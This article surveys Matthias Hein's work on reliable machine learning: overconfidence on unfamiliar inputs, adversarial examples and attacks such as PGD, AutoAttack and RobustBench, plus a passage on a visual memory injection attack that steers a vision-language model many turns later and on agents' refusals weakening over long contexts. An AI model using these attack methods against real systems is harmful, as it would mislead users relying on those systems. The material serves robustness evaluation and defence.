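# Matthias Hein on reliable machine learning and how to test robustness

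## Who Matthias Hein is and what the argument is about

Matthias Hein is a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany. He studies the reliability of neural networks, which are programs that learn a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, by adjusting many numerical weights using examples. These networks do very well on images that resemble their training examples. Hein and various co-authors study how the networks behave on inputs that are unrelated to the task or that someone has altered to cause a mistake, and what would justify trusting them on such inputs.

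According to Bosch's press release *Cyber Valley*, Hein studied physics in Tübingen, took a doctorate in computer science at TU Darmstadt, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics from 2002 to 2007 and taught at Saarland University from 2011. The release announced that Bosch was endowing a chair for Hein in Tübingen with 5.5 million euros over ten years. The University of Tübingen's *Cyber Valley* (2018) dates the announcement to 6 June 2018.

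On its University of Tübingen page, the group says it aims for machine learning models that are robust, that can "correctly specify their domain and their uncertainty", and that people can explain and interpret. A model's domain is the range of inputs it is meant for. The group also helps maintain RobustBench, a public ranking of models by how well they withstand attack.

Three demands recur in Hein's papers, talks and interviews. A classifier should report low confidence on inputs outside its domain. A model should be called robust only if it withstands strong, standardised attacks, and not just the attacks its makers happened to try. Where possible, a proof should replace the test, because a better attack might succeed where one has failed. The last two demands are slightly in tension, because much of Hein's reputation rests on attacks, which cannot provide the guarantees that Hein calls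 for.

### The basic terms

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses turns an image into three raw scores. The softmax function converts these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the classifier assigns 66.5% to cat, 24.5% to dog and 9% to horse. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities, 66.5%. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the confidence to 99.995% without changing the ranking. This calculation does not make the confidence match how often the classifier is right.

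A photograph of a truck is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for this classifier, meaning one unrelated to the task it was built for. The three probabilities must still add up to 100%, so the best available answer is a third for each animal. If the scores are 9, 2 and 1 instead, the confidence is 99.9%, and a safety rule such as "call a human below 90%" does not take effect. Hein raises this problem in his abstract for a talk in Toulouse, which the research institute ANITI (2021) published. He complains that a system that is confident about everything cannot trigger human intervention or switch to a safe state when someone uses it outside its specification.

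Adversarial examples are a different failure. Here the image does belong to the task, but someone has changed it slightly so that the decision becomes wrong. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the sum is above zero. For one picture of a cat, the sum is 0.2. An attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 0.031, and raises all the others by the same amount. Each change lowers the sum by only about 0.0003, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.31, to −0.11, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

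The limit of 8/255 is an example of a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. Digital images usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so under this threat model the attacker can change a pixel with the value 120 to any value from 112 to 128. Writing x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and ε for the limit, the condition is |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. With a limit of 4/255, the attacker in the toy case can move the sum by only 0.16, and the output stays "cat". A claim that a model is robust is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows the threat model.

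The most an attacker can shift the toy classifier's output is the limit multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights, here 10 × 8/255, so simple arithmetic shows whether a given picture is safe. This shortcut does not work for deep networks, which stack many layers of such sums with non-linear steps between them, so evidence of their robustness is harder to obtain.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 unaltered test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of those 95. The network's empirical robustness is then 55%, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy because a stronger attack might break some of the remaining 55. If a mathematical method proves that 35 of the images are safe, the certified robustness of 35% is a lower bound, so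 the true robust accuracy is between 35% and 55%.

The standard attack on deep networks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction in which the network's error grows, and proceeds in small steps:

x_next = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is; α is the step size; and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. With a step size of 3 and a limit of 8, a pixel that starts at 120 goes to 123, 126 and then 129, which the projection resets to 128. After tens or hundreds of steps, the attacker checks whether the output has changed. If it has not, the image may be safe, or the step size may have been a poor choice. Later versions remove some of this guesswork. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026)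 used a variant that sets the step size automatically, which they note outperforms standard PGD.

Adversarial training uses attacks to make a network more robust. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each training image. Adversarial training first runs an attack such as PGD near the image, then reduces the loss at the worst point the attack has found. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 10% on the attacked one. The usual loss, minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.11 on the clean image and 2.30 on the attacked one. Adversarial training therefore still has a large loss to reduce on an image where ordinary training has little left to gain. The resulting defence can be only as strong as the attack used in training, and it targets the threat model its designers chose.

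### What Hein has said in person

Nearly all the papers are joint work, so they are a poor guide to what Hein alone thinks. The most useful personal source is a short 2019 interview, *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*, which CVPR Daily, the daily magazine of a large computer vision conference, ran on the day Hein presented there. In the magazine's paraphrase, Hein thinks that with neural networks "we are in the wild wild west", at least to some extent, and wants to bring some rigour back to deep learning. The quoted words are the magazine's and may not be Hein's own.

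Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that a very common type of network becomes arbitrarily confident far away from its training data. Hein had apparently had the result for a couple of years but hadn't published it because he thought everybody already knew it. People's surprise on hearing it led to the paper.

The magazine interview quotes Hein directly on a more technical point, how to reduce a network's overconfidence. His group tried the obvious remedy of showing the network images of pure noise during training and requiring equal probabilities for all classes. This worked on the noise images themselves, but when the group searched near such an image for a point of high confidence, they still found one. "We are always successful", Hein says. The group's own method therefore borrows from adversarial training by finding the most confident point near each noise image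 and training the network to be uncertain there. Hein, who calls himself "basically an outsider to computer vision", values this perspective "because it's tackling the worst case".

Even so, the improved method only mitigates the problem, and the overconfidence returns far enough from the data. Hein therefore names a provable guarantee as the next step and adds, again in CVPR Daily's paraphrase, that neural networks need such guarantees in general because they are used in autonomous driving and medicine. The conversation already contains all three demands and the reasoning that connects them. A remedy looks fine until somebody attacks it, training against the attack helps, and the problems that remain require proof. Because the conversation is brief and meant to draw an audience to a talk, it can't be expected to cover how much proof is enough or what to do when none is available.

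Hein's talks over the next two years stayed on the same subjects. *Keynote #1* (2020) was part of a workshop on uncertainty and robustness at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Invited Talk #3* (2021), at another ICML workshop a year later, was about evaluating adversarial robustness and about approaches "beyond Adversarial Training". Hein gave *Towards neural networks which know when they don't know* (2021) at a mathematics conference in Bielefeld that August. The Toulouse abstract from February 2021 is the fullest of these documents. In it, besides the complaint about human intervention, Hein announces work on "(certifiably) adversarially robust" detection of OOD inputs, which combines the three demands.

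From 2021 to 2024, Hein ran a project funded by the DFG, the German public research foundation, that addressed foreign and malicious inputs together. Researchers have mostly treated them as separate problems. The project's summary, in the University of Tübingen's *Auf dem Weg zu einer überall verlässlichen Klassifizierung* ("Towards classification that is reliable everywhere"), calls this separation "artificial" and the two problems "inherently linked". The noise experiment shows one such link. A detector that relies on low confidence to catch foreign inputs can be attacked, because a small change to such an input can raise the confidence.

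Hein's other public remarks have less bearing on the argument. In Cyber Valley's *Young talent for artificial intelligence*, from December 2021, he talks about teaching and calls training good people the most important part of the transfer from science to society. A podcast interview followed in February 2022, which Cyber Valley's *Direktdurchwahl* announced alongside conversations with two other researchers. His more recent work is documented in papers, and the University of Tübingen group's news page lists dozens since 2019. The latest entries concern models that combine images with language, including their tendency to describe objects that are not in the picture.

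### Why AI safety funders took an interest

Most of the group's funding comes from typical sources for a German university: the Bosch endowment, the DFG, and the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which supports work on certifying machine learning in healthcare. Two American funders also support the group, for different reasons.

In an undated notice, Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 over three years for Hein's research on "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The foundation used the same phrase for a grant to David Wagner at UC Berkeley, so the wording isn't evidence of how Hein sees those risks. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, according to the University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026). Alexander Meinke, Hein's co-author on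 networks with provably low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, left Hein's group in 2023 and now works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, according to the University of Tübingen's staff page *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein*.

The second funder is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating large language models. Hein's project is joint with Jonas Geiping, whose research group belongs to both the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Schmidt Sciences' *Matthias Hein* says the project studies how and why AI systems become less safe when they operate for extended periods. The programme's reasons for funding such work are familiar from the robustness literature. Schmidt Sciences'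 *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* says that many safety tests are brittle or easy to "train to", and that they often fail under distribution shift and in long interactions.

Other research gives some support to the premise that safety declines over time. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Models that can nominally take in one to two million tokens (word fragments) had already lost more than half their performance at 100,000, on both harmless and harmful tasks. How often they refused harmful requests also changed unpredictably. These results are hard to interpret, since an agent that fails at a harmful task because it now fails at most tasks has not become safer in any useful sense.

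*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty. It compares tasks that state a safety constraint outright with tasks where the agent has to recover it from earlier in the interaction, using both short and long histories. If having to recover the constraint lowered the rate of safely completed tasks by 5 points with short histories and by 20 with long ones, the 15-point difference would be the added effect of length, beyond the effect of having to remember. The paper concludes that longer histories make it harder for agents to apply constraints stated earlier.

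Hein's own recent work on long interactions starts from the older kind of threat. Schlarmann and Hein showed that a picture altered within the familiar 8/255 limit can influence what a vision-language model tells its user many turns later in an otherwise normal conversation, and they ask for safety evaluations that cover long contexts as well as single exchanges. They acknowledge the DFG and a Max Planck doctoral school, not Schmidt Sciences, so the paper should not count as a result of the project with Geiping. The attack also changes only the image, where "a small change" has an agreed meaning. The corresponding threat model is much less clear for an agent that goes wrong after 100,000 tokens of its own history, with no attacker involved.

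## A classifier should know when it does not know

Hein's argument for this demand is practical. A self-driving car with low confidence about a strange camera image can fall back on its other sensors, and a hospital system with low confidence about a scan can refer it to a doctor. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf give both examples in the 2019 paper behind the magazine interview, and call low confidence far from the training data "a minimal requirement for any classifier". Hein's abstract for ANITI makes the same case. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) adds the option of abstaining from an answer.

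The requirement is minimal because it still allows errors on hard cases, such as mistaking a blurred cat for a dog. The classifier only has to avoid high confidence on inputs unlike its training data. The argument depends on having a doctor, a second sensor or a safe state to fall back on, and on false alarms being rare enough that people keep responding to them.

### Why distance makes a network confident

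The 2019 theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, t): it passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The on-off patterns therefore divide the space of all inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the class scores are

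f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row of weights for each class and a holds the constants. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise affine.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that has left a region can't come back. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top class and any other class k is

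α⟨v_top − v_k, x⟩ + a_top − a_k

which grows in proportion to α. The softmax turns a gap that grows without limit into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.5 times the distance from the origin. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^−gap), which gives 0.62 at distance 1, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. The network has learned nothing about inputs at distance 20. Its confidence is nearly 1 there only because the line it fitted to the data keeps rising.

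The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows of weights in a region, and that the input not lie in one of the rare directions where two classes tie for first place. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf think it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would break the first condition.

A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. With a temperature of 10, the gap at distance 20 shrinks from 10 to 1 and the confidence drops to 0.73. At distance 200, however, the confidence is back at 0.99995. Rescaling therefore only makes the overconfidence begin farther away, and it also lowers the confidence on genuine inputs. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because it relies on the same misleading confidence.

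Some classifiers do escape. A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples:

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training example, all the bumps fade to zero, so the classes get nearly equal scores and the softmax gives them nearly equal probabilities. The paper shows that with K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example reaches (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)), where A measures how much the bump weights differ between classes. For ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 keeps every probability between 9% and 11%. A classifier built from these bumps can therefore meet the requirement, but in 2019 the paper listed a similar result for neural networks as an important open problem.

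### Training on the worst noise

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf compared the two remedies that Hein described in the interview. They made noise images, half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixels, then blurred them and restored the contrast. In plain noise training, these images fill half of each batch, and the classifier is trained to give every class equal probability on them. The group's own method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first uses 40 steps of PGD to search near each noise image for the point where the classifier is most confident, changing pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trains on those points instead.

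The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Equal probabilities would mean a confidence of 10%. The test searched for the worst points with 200 steps of PGD, five times as many as in training.

| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | Plain noise training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
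| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst points near noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other things (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Plain noise training fails right next to the noise because random sampling would need far too many images to find all the spots where the classifier is confident, whereas PGD searches for them directly. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, however, plain noise training held confidence at the worst points to 10.2%, slightly better than ACET. This is an exception to Hein's remark to CVPR Daily that such searches always succeed. ACET didn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where its test error was 8.4%, against 8.9% with ordinary training.

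The bottom row is the most troubling for anyone who wants to use the method. ACET changed nothing on photographs of unknown objects, which a deployed classifier is much more likely to receive than blurred random pixels. The paper acknowledges that confidence is harder to reduce on images that resemble those in the original task.

A related objection to the theorem is that it needs inputs that can be scaled up without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so multiplying an image by 20 usually produces something that is no longer an image. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It also reports an experiment that scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back into the permitted range. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images, and the ACET network on 3.4%.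 For networks trained on house numbers, though, ACET only reduced the share to 50.2%. The evidence that overconfidence also occurs within the permitted pixel range therefore comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

### A network with a guarantee

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, took up the open problem. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), adds two density models to the classifier. One estimates how typical an input is of the task, p(x|in), and the other how typical it is of images in general, p(x|out). With M classes, the combined output for class y is

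p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + (λ/M) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out)]

where λ is the assumed ratio of foreign to genuine inputs, which the experiments set to 1. This is a weighted average of the classifier's own answer and a uniform one. With ten classes and a weight of 1% on the task, a classifier that is 100% confident ends up at 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. The ranking of the classes never changes, so the mixing can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

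The guarantee comes from the shape of the density models. Each is a sum of 100 bell curves, and training keeps every curve in the general model wider than any curve in the task model. Narrow curves fall off faster, so the general model dominates far from the data. For any small ε, the theorem gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/M. This holds even if the classifier inside is a ReLU network. A corollary bounds the confidence across a ball of inputs by comparing the highest possible task density there with the lowest possible general density.

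Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the uniform confidence, or 11% for ten classes. They then attacked other methods inside the same balls, using 500 steps of PGD and 50 restarts. An attack succeeded if it raised the confidence above the median for test images. Against outlier exposure, a popular method that trains a classifier to give all classes equal probability on a large collection of real images, every attack succeeded on all five datasets. Against ACET, attacks succeeded on 3% of the noise images for house numbers, 3.5% for CIFAR-100 and none for the other three datasets. ACET therefore came close to CCU in this test, although it has no proven guarantee.

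The guarantee made no visible difference on realistic foreign images. One test measures how often a CIFAR-10 network gives a random CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a random CIFAR-100 image. An ordinary network did so 87.3% of the time, CCU 94.2% and outlier exposure 95.3%. CCU and outlier exposure had both trained on the same large collection of small web images, which probably explains most of the gain. CCU's proof applies where its density models can detect that an input is foreign, but these models compare pixels, which is a poor way to tell whether a photograph shows a known or an unknown animal.

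### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of the single set that ordinary training produces. It averages the predictions of many plausible networks, which tend to agree near the data and disagree far from it. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) argue that ignoring uncertainty about the weights is the main cause of the problem. This revision from Hein's own group is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper's conclusion that only a change of architecture could solve the problem.

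For two classes, a standard approximation puts the averaged confidence at

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Here m is the average gap between the scores and v is its variance across the plausible networks. At large distances, m and the square root of v both grow in proportion to the distance, so the ratio approaches a constant. If the gap is again 0.5 times the distance and its standard deviation equals the distance, the confidence levels off at 69% instead of climbing to 100%. If the standard deviation is only a tenth as large, it levels off at 99.97%. The theorem only keeps the limit below 1, so the word "fixes" in the title overstates the result.

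The method takes little compute because the result still holds if only the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain. The approximation also leaves a trained network's decisions unchanged. The proof covers two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer version lowered the mean confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, but an MNIST network stayed at 99.9%. Treating all the layers as uncertain takes more compute, but it lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

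Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig solved the remaining theoretical problem in a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They add a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The gap between the class scores then grows more slowly than its standard deviation. With a gap of 0.5 times the distance and a variance equal to the distance cubed, confidence is 52% at distance 100 and keeps falling towards 50%. The proof extends to any number of classes, and the addition works on networks that have already been trained. Like the 2019 theorem, though, the proof describes what happens at unlimited distances, which images never reach.

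### Whether models meet the demand today

Most detectors used in practice leave the network unchanged and compute a score afterwards, because few people can retrain the best models. One of the most effective scores uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the class scores. The score is the distance from a new input's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features usually vary (the Mahalanobis distance). Inputs beyond a threshold count as foreign. This approach relaxes the original requirement, since the softmax confidence can stay high on a foreign input as long as another score flags it.

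Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of genuine images pass, and report how many foreign images also pass. The result is unreliable if the foreign images show objects from classes the classifier has learned, and often they did. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used test sets. Objects from ImageNet classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from the Places set and 57% of those from Species, compared with 2.5% in the cleanest set. Some overlaps were obvious, such as a "hayfield" category when hay is an ImageNet class. Others were accidental, such as zebras among the pictures of striped textures.

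These mistakes lower the scores of good models. One picture showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contained oranges, which are. A strong model recognised the oranges and lost marks for its high confidence, while a weaker one misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey and scored better because its confidence was low. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent errors were images that did contain a known object.

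The group's replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the researchers checked every image themselves. Many detectors were better than their published scores suggested, but they also had odd blind spots. The researchers added 17 simple tests with artificial images, such as the plain black or grey ones a broken or covered camera might produce. The Mahalanobis score failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 models. With one model, it accepted every black image, all of which simple softmax confidence rejected.

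In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced this weakness to the length of the feature vector. Dull images produce short vectors, and on many models images with short vectors are scored as familiar. Dividing each vector by its length removed every failure on the three models for which the paper highlights these tests. Those models had previously failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests. Across 44 models and five test sets, the same change cut the average share of foreign images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. The best result on NINCO was 18.4%, compared with 38.7% for a threshold on the same model's softmax confidence.

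Whether 18.4% is good enough depends on how rare foreign inputs are. Suppose a system sees 1,000 images a day and ten of them are foreign. The detector catches about eight, but it also flags 5% of the other 990, so a person has to check about 58 images to find those eight. That may be acceptable for medical scans, but hardly for a car that must hand over control each time it flags an image. The score also has no guarantee. In the worst-case test by Meinke and Hein, attacks on an earlier version of the Mahalanobis score succeeded every time.

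Models that combine images with language raise a similar issue, because a user can ask them about any object. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automatically searches for pictures in which such a model reports an object that isn't there. It first generates images for which, for example, the model answers "yes" to "Can you see a dam in this image?" while a separate object detector finds no dam. It then looks for similar real photographs among billions from the web, and keeps groups of similar images that repeatedly cause the error. For 380 kinds of object and three models, the search found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 groups. One model reported dams in pictures of cartoon frogs and bare feet. In a manual check of images found for one of the models, 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were unclear, so the great majority of the errors were real.

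Many of the images also fooled models that the search had not targeted, with average rates between 11% and 60%. Model size made little difference, with rates of 18% for a model with 72 billion parameters and 19% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Augustin and colleagues turned the hardest cases into a benchmark, on which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of that time, correctly answered "no" for 76.7% of the absent objects. Another model scored 40.9%, compared with 97.3% on an older benchmark. All these models date from early 2025 or before. The questions also required a yes or no answer, so the study shows that the models made systematic errors, but not whether they would have expressed uncertainty if allowed to.

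Artificial Analysis, a testing firm outside Hein's group, addresses that question more directly by counting how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact.

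## Reported robustness is often too high

Hein's second demand, for strong and standardised attacks, matters because an attack that finds no adversarial examples may have been too weak to find them. The people who propose a defence usually also run the attack that tests it, so a weak attack makes their own work look better.

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) had already found that PGD and other established attacks overestimate robustness, sometimes by a wide margin. The gaps were clearest on adversarially trained networks and on networks built for provable robustness. Their own attack uses the flat-sided regions behind the overconfidence theorem, because within a single region a computer can work out the smallest change that alters the decision. A network has too many regions to check them all,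 so the attack samples 400 or 500, concentrating on those near the best answer so far.

A year later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, described how such errors had made it hard to tell good ideas from bad ones. Other researchers had broken so many published defences that nobody could judge a new one without an independent test. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already published testing guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which included warning signs such as an attack that does better without gradients than with them. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the need to tune an attack by hand for every new defence, so they set out to build a test that needed no tuning.

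### Two ways for PGD to fail

Standard PGD uses a fixed step size, and its result depends heavily on the size chosen. Running it for more steps helps little, because the loss usually stops rising after the first few.

Auto-PGD, the replacement, starts with a step size of twice the permitted change and checks its progress at fixed points. In a 100-step run, it checks after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved there. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks on which Croce and Hein compared them.

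The loss itself is the other weak point. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where z stands for the raw scores, p for the probabilities and y for the right class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is right. The probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the gradient gives PGD a direction to follow. Now multiply every score by 100. The network makes exactly the same decisions as before, but the probability of the second class is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. Every term in the formula vanishes and PGD can't move.

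This is gradient masking: the adversarial examples are still there, but the gradients are useless for finding them. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, "logits" being another word for raw scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, because the scale cancels out. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the right one.

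Gradient masking has other causes that a new loss can't remove. In the "k-winners-take-all" defence, each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the local gradient is a poor guide to where an adversarial example lies.

### Four attacks in one

AutoAttack combines four attacks that tend to fail on different networks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a form of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network. Hein co-authored FAB and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

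Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. The table gives the robust accuracy of six of them, in per cent. The networks from Carmon et al., Madry et al., Wang and Zhang, Pang et al. and Xiao et al. classify CIFAR-10 images, and the one from Taghanaki et al. classifies handwritten digits.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
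|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.5 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| Madry | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Taghanaki | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Pang's network has a robust accuracy of 89.5% when the attack uses the cross-entropy loss and zero when it uses the DLR loss. On Xiao's network, the k-winners-take-all defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at 79.3%, the same as on unaltered images. Random search was the most effective attack on that network. In either case, a researcher who relied on the wrong attack would have reported high robustness.

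Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 networks without random components were less robust than reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who had run PGD with 180 restarts. AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than theirs. Gaps of about a point mean little because some of the original figures came from only part of the test set.

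The large gaps changed the ranking. Zhang and Xu's network had the highest reported figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 68.7%, and Wang and Zhang's had the second highest, 66.9%. Under AutoAttack, both fell below Madry's 2018 network, the standard example of plain adversarial training. Carmon's network, third by reported figures, came first. A researcher who used the published numbers to choose what to build on would probably have chosen badly, which is the harm Croce and Hein had complained of.

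### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (2021), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, with Hein as the last author, introduced a public ranking with three conditions for entry. A network must have gradients that are not generally zero, must give the same output every time it receives the same image, and must not run an optimisation of its own while classifying. The organisers argue that defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Entrants also need a public paper and normally have to hand over the trained network so that the organisers can repeat the test.

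The organisers treat AutoAttack's figure as provisional. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reached, since this suggests gradient masking. Xiao's network prompted the rule, because its robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Square Attack was run 30 times instead of once. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy any attack has reached.

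In April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench was still one from 2023, trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 42.67%. The better of the two CIFAR-100 networks in the 2020 study had a robust accuracy of 28.4%, so there has been real progress, but the 2023 network still misclassifies more than half the images under changes of at most 8/255.

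The second entry, MeanSparse, shows why the extra column matters. It adds an operation to the first-place network, and AutoAttack measures its robust accuracy at 44.78%, an apparent gain of two points. A further attack, which replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, lowers this to 42.25%, slightly below the figure for the network without the addition.

Croce and colleagues also used the collection to check how training for robustness affects the detection of OOD inputs. Networks trained to resist per-pixel changes were generally worse than ordinary ones at detecting these inputs. A network by Augustin, Meinke and Hein, trained for both purposes under a limit on the total size of the change, did better than ordinary ones. The conflict is therefore avoidable, but networks have to be trained deliberately to avoid it.

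### Attacks made by hand

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no fixed set of attacks can show whether a defence works, because for every attack somebody can build a worthless defence that happens to stop it. For example, multiplying the scores by 100 stops PGD with cross-entropy. An evaluator therefore has to study each defence and design an "adaptive attack" on its weakest part.

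Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them with known techniques. Nearly all the defences' authors had already tried their own adaptive attacks. One defence gave each class a detector and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class approved it. Its authors had attacked it by raising the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, which used much of the permitted change on detectors that did not affect the decision. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, and robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

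AutoAttack can't be applied directly to defences with detectors. Of the four defences that both teams tested, it only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues want authors to focus only on adaptive attacks and to use older attacks as a sanity check. They also argued that nobody could automate this work. That is convincing for a fixed program, but an AI agent that read a defence's code and designed an attack for it would be doing what they ask.

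Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the "minimal test" for a new defence and said it was not the ultimate attack, so they claimed less for it than this criticism might suggest. But they did call it suitable for randomised defences, which RobustBench excluded a year later.

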